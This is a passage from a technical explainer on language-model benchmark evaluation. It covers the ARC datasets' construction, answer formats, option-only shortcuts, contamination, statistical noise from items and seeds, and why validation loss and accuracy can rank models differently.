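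A question went into the Challenge part only if both methods got it wrong. The barometer question is in the Easy part because many web pages mention measuring air pressure with a barometer, and "barometer" often appears near "pressure". Both methods failed on the question about which property of a mineral can be identified by looking at it. The search found no sentence close to the right answer, luster, and "mineral" appears unusually often near the wrong options "mass" and "hardness".

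"Challenge" therefore means hard for two simple methods, not necessarily for pupils. Both parts have a similar mix of questions from different school years, with 41% of each coming from eighth-grade exams. But the more advanced systems of 2018 also did poorly on the Challenge part. The best one scored 27.1% on it, which wasn't significantly better than guessing, and 59.0% on the Easy part.

The selection rule may also make the Challenge part harder for small language models. When Clark and colleagues reran the search method with a different collection of text, it scored 20.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing. It probably chose some of the same wrong options with both collections. A small language model that has mostly learned which words occur together may choose those options too, which could help explain why small models stay close to 25% for so long.

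### Facts, reading and inference

Clark and colleagues sorted 100 Challenge questions by the knowledge and reasoning they require, but gave only an example of each type, with no definitions. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, wrote definitions and had ten annotators label about 200 questions. At least three people labelled each question, and the researchers combined their rankings to find its main type:

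| Main type of knowledge | Questions | Main type of reasoning | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 78 | Comparing the options given | 63 |
| Causes and processes | 39 | Matching a fact in other words | 38 |
| Experimental method | 25 | Applying facts to an imagined case | 27 |
| Definitions | 24 | Explaining from one fact | 25 |
| Purpose | 21 | Combining two or more facts | 19 |
| Calculation | 6 | Comparing things | 11 |
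| Physical relationships | 6 | Calculation, physical relationships or analogy | 16 |

The questions most often require recalling facts, and few have combining facts as their main label. The count for combining facts is probably too low, because the labeling instructions gave most other labels priority over it.

The knowledge labels are more reliable than the reasoning labels. All the annotators chose the same main type of knowledge for 64 of 192 questions, but the same main type of reasoning for only 27. The paper reports a kappa of 0.342 for knowledge and −0.683 for reasoning. The reasoning figure must be a mistake, since this kind of kappa can't fall below −0.5 with three or more annotators. The paper's agreement counts suggest a value of about 0.2, which is still weak.

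This is difficult partly because the reasoning a question needs depends on what the reader already knows. For example, one question is about how giant redwoods change energy from one form to another. Someone who has read that trees turn solar energy into chemical energy only has to recognise the answer, while someone who has read this only about plants in general also has to use the fact that trees are plants. Two language models could differ in the same way, even if both answer correctly.

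Boratko and colleagues also tested how much finding the right facts helps. DrQA, an older reading program, answered 7 of 47 questions correctly when given sentences returned by a search, and 27 when given sentences that annotators had picked as relevant. This suggests that finding the facts was a large part of the problem. However, the annotators could check which option was correct while they searched, so their sentences may have mentioned it more often than the others. That alone could have raised DrQA's score, because it chose the option that best matched a phrase from the sentences.

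### What a gain on ARC says about an architecture

Larger models tend to memorise more of their training text, so this ambiguity matters when an architectural change alters the number of parameters. If a new design has a third of the baseline's parameters and scores three points lower on ARC-Challenge, it may have stored fewer facts or be worse at combining the facts it has. A gain is just as ambiguous, because a model can improve by memorising a conclusion that it previously had to work out.

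Researchers could check by putting the relevant facts in the prompt. One Challenge question is about what happens to a rocket's mass and weight once it escapes Earth's gravity. The prompt could state that weight is the force of gravity on an object and that mass doesn't depend on gravity. If the gap between the two architectures closed on questions like this, the weaker model had probably lacked the facts. If the gap remained, poorer inference would be more likely, although the weaker model might also be worse at using its prompt.

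WorldTree, a dataset described by Boratko and colleagues, could supply many of the facts. For more than 2,000 of AI2's school science questions, it gives an explanation of the answer as a set of separate facts. Researchers would have to add facts about the wrong options too, or the right option might stand out just because the prompt mentioned it.

A simpler check is to test each fact on its own, for example by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to "mass" and "weight" after "The force of gravity on an object is its". If both architectures score equally well on the separate facts but one does better on questions that combine them, that is much stronger evidence of better reasoning than a higher ARC score.

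### How much of the difficulty came from the format

In 2024, Łukasz Borchmann argued in *In Case You Missed It* that ARC-Challenge looked much harder than ARC-Easy mainly because of how evaluators scored it. A pupil taking the exam can compare the options and rule some out, but a model can't do this in cloze format.

The annotators' labels support this argument. For about a third of the questions, they labeled the main type of reasoning as comparing the options, which Boratko and colleagues call question logic. One example is "Which item below is not made from a material grown in nature?", with the options a cotton shirt, a wooden chair, a plastic spoon and a grass basket. Without the options, thousands of answers would be right, and a model would have no particular reason to assign a high probability to "a plastic spoon".

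The gap between ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge scores can change a lot with the format. In the results that Gu and colleagues reported for Llama 3 8B, the gap was 29.5 points in cloze format and 13.1 in multiple-choice format. The Challenge questions were still harder in multiple-choice format, with an error rate 2.7 times that of the Easy questions, compared with 3.2 times in cloze format.

Some evaluators now show the model all the options. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for fine-tuning methods, lists them and tells the model to reply with a letter. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) runs ARC-Challenge both with direct answers and with written reasoning first. Architecture researchers mostly still use cloze format, because small base models often can't answer with letters. Their ARC-Challenge scores are therefore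 useful for comparing similar models, but understate how many questions a model might answer correctly if it saw the options.

### Answering from the options alone

Showing the options together creates another problem, because a model may be able to guess the answer from them alone. In one ARC question, the options are a glass bottle, a metal can, a plastic bottle and an apple core. Even without the question, a reader might guess that it is about decay and choose the apple core.

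*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open models on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU, using prompts that included worked examples and gave the lettered options without the question. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct.

To find out why, they first tested for memorised answers by giving the models each question with four identical copies of the right answer, with blank options or with no options. A model could then find the right letter only by remembering it, and almost none of the scores were above the baseline. They also trained an older model, T5, on the options alone. It reached 72.1% on HellaSwag but stayed near the baseline on ARC. This suggests that ARC has few consistent clues in its wording, probably because the same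 exam writers wrote the right and wrong options.

Some of the success came from inferring the missing question. The researchers had LLaMA-2 70B guess the question from the options and then answer its own guess. In 43 cases where the model chose the right option and its guessed question was answerable, the guess meant the same as the real question 42% of the time. In a separate sample of 100 guesses, 28 matched the real question, 57 were answerable but different, and 15 were unanswerable. A person who answered the guessed questions with the help of Google would have scored about 45% on the real ones. Inferring the question can therefore raise a score well above chance, and it requires some knowledge of science.

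*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into an automated audit. Three strong language models see only the options for each item, choose an answer and guess the question. An item counts as having a shortcut if they choose the right option but their guess doesn't match the real question. The audit also searches the web for copies of each item and checks its writing against 19 rules from education research.

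| Share of items with | ARC | PIQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| a copy online | 38% | 5% | under 1% |
| a shortcut in the options | 6% | 20% | 14% |
| two or more writing flaws | 43% | 92% | 100% |

ARC looks best on shortcuts and writing, as one might expect of professionally written exams. The writing figures exaggerate the difference, because one rule forbids unfinished sentences, which HellaSwag uses by design. The 6% may also be too low, because many ARC items are online. A model might recall the question that goes with a set of options, and the audit would count this as a good inference.

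Contamination is ARC's weak point in this comparison, since flashcard and tutoring sites copy exam questions. The share of questions with copies online may be above 38%, because the search missed many copies that people found, though a copy online isn't necessarily in a model's training data. Ten models from four companies averaged 90% on the questions with copies and 87% on the rest, so the effect looks small for strong models. As with WinoGrande, it could be larger when comparing two architectures that memorise at different rates.

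Models' ability to answer correctly from the options alone doesn't necessarily distort their rankings. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) compared how models ranked on a collection of question-answering tests and on a version modified to limit the advantage of guessing from the options. It concluded that this ability wasn't the main reason for the models' ranks. In cloze format, a model can't compare the options, so it can't raise its score by picking the odd one out.

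### The floor effect

Small models often score no better than chance on ARC-Challenge. This is a floor effect, in which a test is so hard that models that differ in ability all score about the same. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) give the example of a small Mamba model that never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, although its loss on the correct answers fell smoothly as its training loss fell.

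Both can happen because accuracy changes only when the right option overtakes the best wrong one. The log-probabilities for one question might develop as follows:

| Stage of training | Right option | Best wrong option | Difference | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −8.0 | −6.5 | −1.5 | no |
| Middle | −5.0 | −4.5 | −0.5 | no |
| Late | −3.5 | −3.6 | +0.1 | yes |

Between the early and middle stages, the loss on the right answer falls from 8.0 to 5.0, but the model still gets the question wrong. If training stopped there, accuracy would not reflect any of this progress. Two architectures could score the same even if one were much closer to getting many questions right.

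However, loss on the right answer can exaggerate progress. In the example, the wrong option also became more probable, perhaps because the model had learned how exam answers are usually worded. Only 1.0 of the 3.0-point gain in the right option's log-probability helped the model tell the two options apart. Researchers can check for this by also reporting the average difference in log-probability between the right option and the most probable wrong one.

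Heineman and colleagues' results suggest that answer loss is more useful than accuracy when scores are near the floor. With their 150-million-parameter models, measuring bits per byte on the right answer instead of accuracy made ARC-Challenge better at predicting results at a larger size. It made no difference on ARC-Easy, where models of that size already score well above chance. For models this small, it makes sense to report accuracy on ARC-Easy and answer loss on both parts. It also makes sense not to treat equal ARC-Challenge accuracies near 25% as evidence that two architectures are equally good.

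## How large a difference must be before it counts

Two equally good architectures can score differently because each score comes from a limited number of questions and, usually, a single training run. Chance variation in the choice of questions or in the training run can change a score by more than half a point.

### The error from a limited set of questions

In cloze format a model gives the same answers every time, so the uncertainty in its score comes from the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random sample from an unlimited pool of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between the model's score on the sample and its score on the whole pool.

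Suppose a model would get a share $p$ of that supply right. Each item scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance, the average squared distance from $p$, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent items add up, so the number of right answers out of $n$ has variance $np(1-p)$. Accuracy is that number divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard error is the square root of the result:

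$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. If two models answer separate sets of questions, their squared errors add, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.41 times as large as that of one score. The table applies this to scores that a model of one or two billion parameters might get:

| Test | Accuracy | Items | Standard error, in points | Difference needed at the 95% level |
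|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 60% | 10,042 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| PIQA | 75% | 1,838 | 1.01 | 2.8 |
| WinoGrande | 60% | 1,267 | 1.38 | 3.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40% | 1,172 | 1.43 | 4.0 |
| Mean of the four | 58.8% | | 0.57 | 1.6 |

The last row is the square root of the sum of the four squared standard errors, divided by four. A claimed gain of 0.5 points in the mean is smaller than the standard error of one model's mean. Two equally good models tested on separate sets of questions would differ by at least 0.5 points more than half the time.

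The formula assumes that the items are independent. Miller found that the true standard error was three times the simple one on DROP, where many questions share a passage. In this suite, the assumption fails most obviously on WinoGrande, where nearly half of the validation sentences form pairs of twins. The effect is probably small. In Elazar and colleagues' results for their fine-tuned RoBERTa, the correlation between getting one twin right and getting the other right was about 0.36, which would raise the standard error from 1.4 to 1.5 points.

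### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two architectures normally answer the same questions, and a hard question tends to be hard for both. A paired test uses this by looking only at the questions on which they disagree. Suppose an old and a new model get these results on HellaSwag:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 5,325 | 700 |
| Old model wrong | 800 | 3,217 |

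The old model scores 60.0% and the new one 61.0%. The 8,542 items on which both are right or both are wrong contribute nothing to the difference. It comes from the other 1,500, which the new model wins by 800 to 700. If the new model alone gets $b$ items right and the old model alone gets $c$ right, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

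The paired standard error of the one-point gain is 0.39 points, which gives a 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.8 points. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 0.69 points and an interval of −0.4 to 2.3. The gain is therefore statistically significant with the paired test but not with the unpaired one.

The benefit depends on how strongly the two models' results correlate. If their standard errors are equal and the correlation is $r$, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by $1-r$. (Miller says that a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a third, but the paper's own formula gives a half.)

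Even in a paired comparison, the half-point gain in the mean is too small to count. If the models disagree on 15% of the items in each test, as in the example, the standard error of the difference in the four-test mean is 0.46 points, so the gain is only about one standard error.

A paired test needs each model's result on every item. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that runs such comparisons on output from the EleutherAI harness. A reader who has only the published averages must use the unpaired formula, which usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference between models.

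### Training the same model twice

A paired test can show that one trained model beats another, but not that its architecture is better, because the same architecture gets a different score when trained with a different random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the starting values of the parameters and often the order of the training text.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this effect in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten seven-billion-parameter models of the Llama 2 design, each on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, and varied only the starting values. Their tests didn't include WinoGrande but did include COPA, a test of cause and effect with just 100 items.

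| Test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds | 95% margin from the choice of items | 2.77 × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 0.21 | ±0.93 | 0.6 |
| PIQA | 76.9% | 0.41 | ±1.99 | 1.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.7% | 0.80 | ±2.74 | 2.2 |
| COPA | 78.8% | 2.15 | ±8.30 | 6.0 |

Scores vary less between seeds than one might expect from the margins of error for the choice of questions, because all ten models answered the same questions. An easy set of questions would have raised all ten scores together.

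The last column shows how far apart the scores of two single runs must be before seed noise becomes an unlikely explanation. The factor 2.77 is 1.96 times the square root of 2, which is included because both runs vary. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applies the same rule to speech models. A gain from one run per architecture should exceed this threshold and also pass the paired test.

The five smallest models of Lahoti and colleagues span one point on PIQA, with the Transformer scoring highest. If all five architectures were equally good and seed noise were the same as in the table, the best and worst would still differ by about 0.95 points on average, so luck is enough to explain the Transformer's lead.

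Seed noise may be larger in the kind of run that architecture researchers can afford. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Accuracy varied by 2 to 4 points between seeds, although HellaSwag was relatively stable. It still varied a lot when the order of the text was fixed and only the starting values changed. If 2 to 4 points is the full range over eight runs, the standard deviation is roughly 0.7 to 1.4 points, similar to or somewhat above the ARC-Challenge figure in the table. Allen-Zhu concluded that many architecture comparisons at this scale are statistically unreliable, and turned to artificial tasks that each test one skill.

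In fine-tuning, noise from random seeds can exceed the error from the choice of test items. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs was roughly twice the usual error bar.

The choice of checkpoint also adds noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman and colleagues found that ARC-Challenge accuracy varied by up to 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. Reporting the best of those checkpoints instead of the last would raise the score by about 0.8 points on average, with no improvement to the architecture.

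They also trained 20 models of that size, ten with different starting values and ten with the text in different orders. Tests whose scores varied a lot between late checkpoints also varied a lot between runs, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for text order. The late checkpoints of a single run are therefore enough to show which tests are noisy, though not exactly how much each test's score would vary between runs.

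Validation loss varies much less between seeds than benchmark accuracy does. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) retrained four designs with three seeds each in one of its smallest settings. The new design's loss was only 0.015 lower than another design's, but the difference was statistically significant, and the reported test statistic implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.003. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) trained a model of 5.5 million parameters with five seeds and got a perplexity of 13.85 with a standard deviation of 0.046, which is also about 0.003 in loss. If seed noise is similar at 1.5 billion parameters, the 0.026 gap in loss between Mamba-3 and the Transformer is about six times its standard error.

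### Eight models with different rankings by loss and accuracy

*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this noise affects a results table. The paper studies how to train a model when text is scarce and has to be repeated many times. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on only 75 million tokens of text. With ordinary training, validation loss was lowest after 16 passes and then rose as the model began to memorise the text.

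To delay this, they varied the training examples by replacing some tokens with random ones, reversing half of the passages, or sometimes training the model to predict a token further ahead. The architecture stayed the same throughout, but the results have the same form as those of an architecture comparison. The last column is the mean of HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, and leaves out COPA.

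| Change to the training examples | Validation loss | Mean of five tests | COPA | Mean of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| replace 5%, reverse, look ahead | 3.792 | 42.9% | 58% | 39.1% |
| reverse, look ahead | 3.824 | 42.1% | 55% | 38.9% |
| replace 15% | 3.826 | 42.5% | 54% | 39.7% |
| look ahead | 3.870 | 43.3% | 60% | 39.2% |
| replace 15%, reverse | 3.884 | 41.2% | 50% | 39.1% |
| replace 15%, look ahead | 3.909 | 41.2% | 52% | 38.4% |
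| reverse | 3.910 | 42.5% | 56% | 39.1% |
| none (baseline) | 4.000 | 41.0% | 50% | 38.7% |

All seven changes lowered the loss and raised the five-test mean. However, the model with the lowest loss came second on accuracy, and the most accurate model had the fourth-lowest loss. Chen and colleagues conclude that lower loss brings better accuracy overall, but individual scores at this size are too noisy to rank the methods.

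Seven wins out of seven is weaker evidence for the first half of that conclusion than it seems, because all seven comparisons use the same baseline run. If all eight configurations were equally good, the baseline would still come last by chance one time in eight.

Most of the gains come from COPA. With 100 items and scores near 50%, its standard error is 5 points, which adds one point of error to a five-test mean. Without COPA, the largest gain is 1.0 points instead of 2.3, and one of the seven changes falls below the baseline. Guessing would average 37.5% on the remaining four tests, and all eight models score close to that. On PIQA, where the baseline was furthest above chance, six of the seven changes lowered the score.

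The losses differ by up to 0.208, many times the seed noise measured in other small models, so most of the ranking by loss is probably real. The ranking by accuracy is mostly noise, so its mismatch with the ranking by loss is not evidence that loss is a poor measure of ability.

### Averaging the suite

Averaging reduces noise less than one might hope. In the four-test mean from the first table, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge supply about 76% of the variance and HellaSwag about 5%, so the noisiest tests have the most influence on whether a small gain appears. Pooling all the items instead would give HellaSwag 70% of the weight, so the result would mostly reflect performance on HellaSwag.

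Unequal chance levels cause another problem. Going from guessing to a perfect score adds 75 points on HellaSwag but only 50 on PIQA, so equal progress on the two moves the mean by different amounts. Researchers can rescale each score $s$ by its chance level $g$:

$$s' = \frac{s-g}{1-g}$$

The rescaled score is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. But rescaling doubles the standard error on two-option tests and raises it by a third on four-option tests. WinoGrande alone then accounts for almost half the variance of the mean score.

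Scores on the tests are also correlated. Errors from the choice of items are independent between tests, but a lucky training run may do well on several tests at once. With the seed noise that Madaan and colleagues measured, the mean of HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge has a standard deviation of 0.31 points if the three scores vary independently, and 0.47 if they are perfectly correlated. Winning on all the tests is therefore weaker evidence than winning on the same number of independent tests.

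Adding tests can make a suite less informative. Heineman and colleagues measured the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the spread between models divided by the variation between checkpoints. For models trained with about as much computation as OLMo 2 1B, the ratio was 39.8 for HellaSwag alone and 19.1 for an average of nine tests that included HellaSwag.

Choosing tests after seeing the results makes a chance difference more likely to pass for a real one. If a new architecture is no better than the old one, a researcher who checks ten independent tests at the 5% level has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference. Chen and colleagues began with ten tests and dropped five that showed no useful differences between their models. This is a reasonable way to remove tests on which the models do no better than guessing, but it also favours tests whose scores vary a lot by chance.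 COPA's scores vary the most because it has so few questions. Naming the tests and the averaging rule before training avoids this problem.

### Reducing the noise

The most direct remedy is to train each architecture several times. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the 95% level, the number of seeds per architecture is roughly

$$k = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

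where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. With the figures from Madaan and colleagues, detecting a half-point difference takes about 3 seeds on HellaSwag, 11 on PIQA and 40 on ARC-Challenge. Forty runs per architecture is out of the question for most researchers. Even three can be too expensive at full size, which is why *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* repeated only a small setting.

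Adding items reduces the error from the choice of items. If two models disagree on 15% of items, a paired test needs about 47,000 items for the same chance of detecting a half-point difference, nearly five times as many as HellaSwag has. But extra items don't remove the noise from training. Heineman and colleagues found that, on some benchmarks, going beyond about 1,000 items brought little improvement. A 300-item sample of ARC-Easy was less noisy than a machine-written benchmark with about 30,000 items.

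Shortening a test to save time makes its scores noisier. When Madaan and colleagues tried a published selection of 100 HellaSwag items, chosen to represent the whole test, the standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.21 points to more than 2.

Researchers can also average the scores of the last few checkpoints, which needs no extra training. Heineman and colleagues tested whether this made small models' scores better predictors of which training text would be best for a larger model. For accuracy averaged over 30 tests, the share of correct predictions rose from 62% to 77%. For the suite's individual tests, the share hardly changed. It went from 71.1% to 72.3% for HellaSwag and from 72.8% to 72.3% for PIQA. When two models are compared, their averages should cover the same checkpoints. The final comparison should wait until training is complete, because Wang and colleagues report that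 rankings can reverse while the learning rate is falling.

The remaining option is to replace accuracy with bits per byte on the correct answer, which also reflects small changes in probability. Heineman and colleagues compared the two measures in one-billion-parameter models. The forecast error in the table is the relative error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's result from models with up to one billion parameters.

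| Test | Signal-to-noise, accuracy | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Forecast error, accuracy | Forecast error, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 3.6 | 10.3% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 9.7% | 2.1% |

The improvement is largest on ARC. Results on WinoGrande are mixed. Its signal-to-noise ratio fell slightly, but when Heineman and colleagues used 150-million-parameter models to predict how larger ones would rank, predictions based on bits per byte were right 75.0% of the time, while those based on accuracy were right 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. A small lead in WinoGrande accuracy at that size is therefore almost useless for predicting which architecture will do better at larger sizes.

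However, those percentages measure how well bits per byte in a small model predicts bits per byte in a larger one, not how well it predicts which larger model will answer more questions correctly.

Other continuous measures can look better than they are. Madaan and colleagues measured the probability that a model gives to its answer, and divided the mean by the standard deviation between seeds. The ratio was 1,641 on PIQA, against 199 for accuracy. But most of that mean is the chance level, since the average probability was 0.517 and guessing gives 0.5. With chance subtracted from each mean, the ratio is about 53 for probability and 70 for accuracy. Accuracy also has the higher ratio on HellaSwag after this correction, while probability still has the higher ratio on ARC-Challenge.

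Bits per byte on the answer is close to another validation loss, measured on a small set of test answers. On WinoGrande, it mostly measures how well the model predicts the end of a sentence, and only partly whether the model connects the sentence with the right noun. On both WinoGrande and ARC, it can improve without the model choosing the right option more often, so it works best alongside accuracy and the margin between the right option and the highest-scoring wrong one.

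## Why a model with lower loss can score worse

Loss and test scores sometimes rank two models differently because of noise. But the rankings could still differ with unlimited test items and many training runs, because loss and accuracy measure different things. A model can lower its loss without getting more test items right, either by better predicting tokens unrelated to the test or by making less overconfident predictions.

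### Few tokens depend on any one ability

Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word or the "of" after "in front". Few depend on, say, remembering a name from two pages earlier. If tokens of type $k$ make up a share $f_k$ of the validation text and have an average loss of $L_k$, the validation loss is

$$L = \sum_k f_k L_k$$

A change in $L_k$ therefore moves the validation loss by only $f_k$ times as much. Suppose 1% of tokens require the model to recall a detail from earlier in the text:

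| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the other 99% of tokens | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| Loss on the 1% that need recall | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Validation loss | 2.495 | 2.485 |

Model B would probably do much worse than A on a test that depends on recall, even though its lower validation loss would make it look like the better architecture. On tokens that need recall, A typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, and B only about 2%. If only one token in 1,000 needed recall, this difference would change the validation loss by just 0.002, less than the seed noise of about 0.003 in the small models described earlier.

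The same problem affects the evaluation of models on long documents. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Fang and colleagues, who argued that averaging over thousands of tokens hides the few that matter and proposed a measure based on far fewer tokens. The paper also cites a finding that a model can keep a low perplexity on a document even when it cannot access the relevant information in it.

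Researchers who care about one ability can separately report the loss on the tokens relevant to it. They should choose those tokens before seeing the results, for the same reason they should choose their tests in advance.

### Loss doesn't depend on the wrong options

Validation loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the text that actually occurs. A multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of particular wrong answers. Here is how the log-probabilities for one question might change with more training or a new architecture:

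| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right option | −12.0 | −11.8 |
| Distractor | −12.1 | −11.6 |
| Difference | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Counts as correct | yes | no |

The right option has become 22% more probable, so the loss on it has fallen, but the model now picks the distractor because that has become 65% more probable.

The right option and the distractor can both become more probable, because almost all the probability goes to continuations that aren't among the options. An option with a log-probability of −12, for example, has a probability of about six in a million. Learning how exam answers are worded can raise the probability of both options, as in the earlier ARC example. The effect should be especially strong on PIQA, where the two solutions are often nearly identical.

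Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined this effect in five families of language models and twelve multiple-choice tests. They converted the log-probability of the right option to a probability, divided that by the total probability of all the listed options, and then measured accuracy by checking whether the right option had the highest probability. Over these steps, the relationship between the scores and training computation weakened.

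Predicting accuracy requires knowing how the probability of each wrong option will change, and validation loss doesn't contain that information. In the example above, the right option's probability rises, but its share of the two options' combined probability falls from 52% to 45% because the wrong option's probability rises proportionally more.

Such reversals don't necessarily lower the score on a whole test. If the distractors' probabilities changed at random, about as many answers would go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and any general gain for the right options would still raise accuracy over thousands of items. The score falls only if distractors tend to gain more than right options do. This could happen on ARC-Challenge, where word associations tend to point to a wrong option, so a model that improved mainly at word association could lower its validation loss and get more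 questions wrong.

### Loss depends on confidence

A test score depends on which option comes first, while loss also depends on how much probability the model gives it. Take a task with two options and a model that always gives its preferred option the same probability $c$, its confidence. If the model is right on a share $a$ of the questions, its average loss is

$$L = -a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

A model with an accuracy of 0.70 and a confidence of 0.70 has a loss of 0.61. A model with an accuracy of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.95 has a loss of 0.79. The second model gets more questions right but has a higher loss because its loss on each wrong answer is 3.0, compared with 1.2 for the first.

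For a given accuracy, loss is lowest when the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence equals its accuracy. If the second model lowered its confidence to 0.75 without changing any answers, its loss would fall to 0.56 and it would beat the first model on both loss and accuracy.

Veličković and colleagues use this simplified set-up to draw equal-perplexity curves. Each curve shows how accurate a model must be, at each level of confidence, to match the loss of some starting model. For a starting loss $L$ and a new confidence $c'$, the accuracy required is

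$$a' = \frac{L+\ln(1-c')}{\ln(1-c')-\ln c'}$$

These are the values for matching the first model's loss of 0.61:

| Confidence | Accuracy required |
|---|---|
| 60% | 75% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

A model with 95% confidence and 80% accuracy would have a higher loss than the original, although it gets ten more questions in every hundred right. As confidence approaches 100%, so does the accuracy needed to match the original's loss, because a single mistake made with complete certainty would make the loss infinite.

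Too little confidence can raise a model's loss even when its accuracy is high. A model with 80% accuracy and 60% confidence has a loss of 0.59, while one with 74% accuracy and 75% confidence has a loss of 0.57. A researcher who chose by loss would pick the less accurate model.

These examples probably exaggerate the danger for validation loss. Pretraining lowers this kind of loss, so it pushes a model towards good calibration on text like its training text. Large errors in confidence are more likely on unfamiliar text. To check whether confidence explains a difference in loss, a researcher can divide each model's raw scores for the next token by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. This changes the model's confidence but not which token it ranks first. If choosing the best temperature for each model on separate text removes the difference in loss,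 the difference came mostly from confidence.

### A theorem about copying

Veličković and colleagues also prove that a Transformer can make a mistake that hardly affects its loss. In their task, the model copies a string of 0s and 1s. Given 01010 and a stop symbol, it has to write 01010.

Suppose a model can copy some endless pattern, such as all zeros, correctly and confidently at every length. The theorem says that, once the string is long enough, there is always another string of the same length that the model copies wrongly, even though its loss on that string is almost as low as on the first. The proof goes as follows:

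1. Take a long string that the model copies correctly, and flip one bit.
2. Pasten and colleagues proved in 2025 that the output probabilities of such a model barely change if only a tiny share of the input changes and the last symbol stays the same. In a long enough string, one bit is a tiny share.
3. The model therefore writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong.
4. The loss averages over all the bits, so the cost of one mistake shrinks as the string gets longer.

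Suppose the model gives the right bit a probability of 0.999 everywhere except at the flipped position, where the right bit gets 0.001. Its loss is 0.070 on a string of 100 bits, 0.0079 on 1,000 bits and 0.0017 on 10,000 bits, compared with 0.0010 on the string it copies perfectly. A test that required an exact copy would mark the flipped string wrong at every length.

The theorem covers decoder-only Transformers, the standard design for language models, with most of the position encodings in common use. It assumes that the model always writes its most probable bit and that the software keeps every probability above some small minimum, which limits the penalty for a mistake. A similar result holds when the model chooses bits at random according to their probabilities, provided it is confident enough to make an error anywhere in the original string unlikely.

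Veličković and colleagues compared a string of zeros with a string of zeros ending in a 1. They used a small Transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits, and Google's Gemma 3 4B, which they asked to copy the strings. As the strings grew longer, the probability the models assigned to the final 1 fell sharply, while the losses on the two strings moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

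The theorem has limited bearing on ordinary pretraining. It proves that a failing string exists, without showing that such strings are common, and it compares one model on two inputs instead of comparing two models. The loss is also slightly different, because Veličković and colleagues feed the model its own earlier output, while validation loss uses the true earlier tokens. The nearest everyday case is probably a long document in which one changed digit decides the answer. Items in the suite are much shorter, so they lack the long stretch of easy tokens that would keep the average loss low despite a mistake.

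A second experiment is closer to the problem of choosing between models. The researchers trained a Transformer on parity, the task of working out whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. They trained it for 5,000 steps on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, checkpoints with lower loss tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The most accurate checkpoint on these longer strings had one of the highest losses and was among the most confident.

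All these checkpoints come from a single run on an artificial task, and Transformers are known to handle parity badly on strings longer than those they trained on, so the reversal may be much weaker elsewhere. The contrast is still relevant to architecture research because validation text usually resembles the training text, so validation loss should be a good guide to performance on similar text. Test questions can look quite different from most training text, and a model's confidence may be less appropriate for them.

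### Equal loss, different results after fine-tuning

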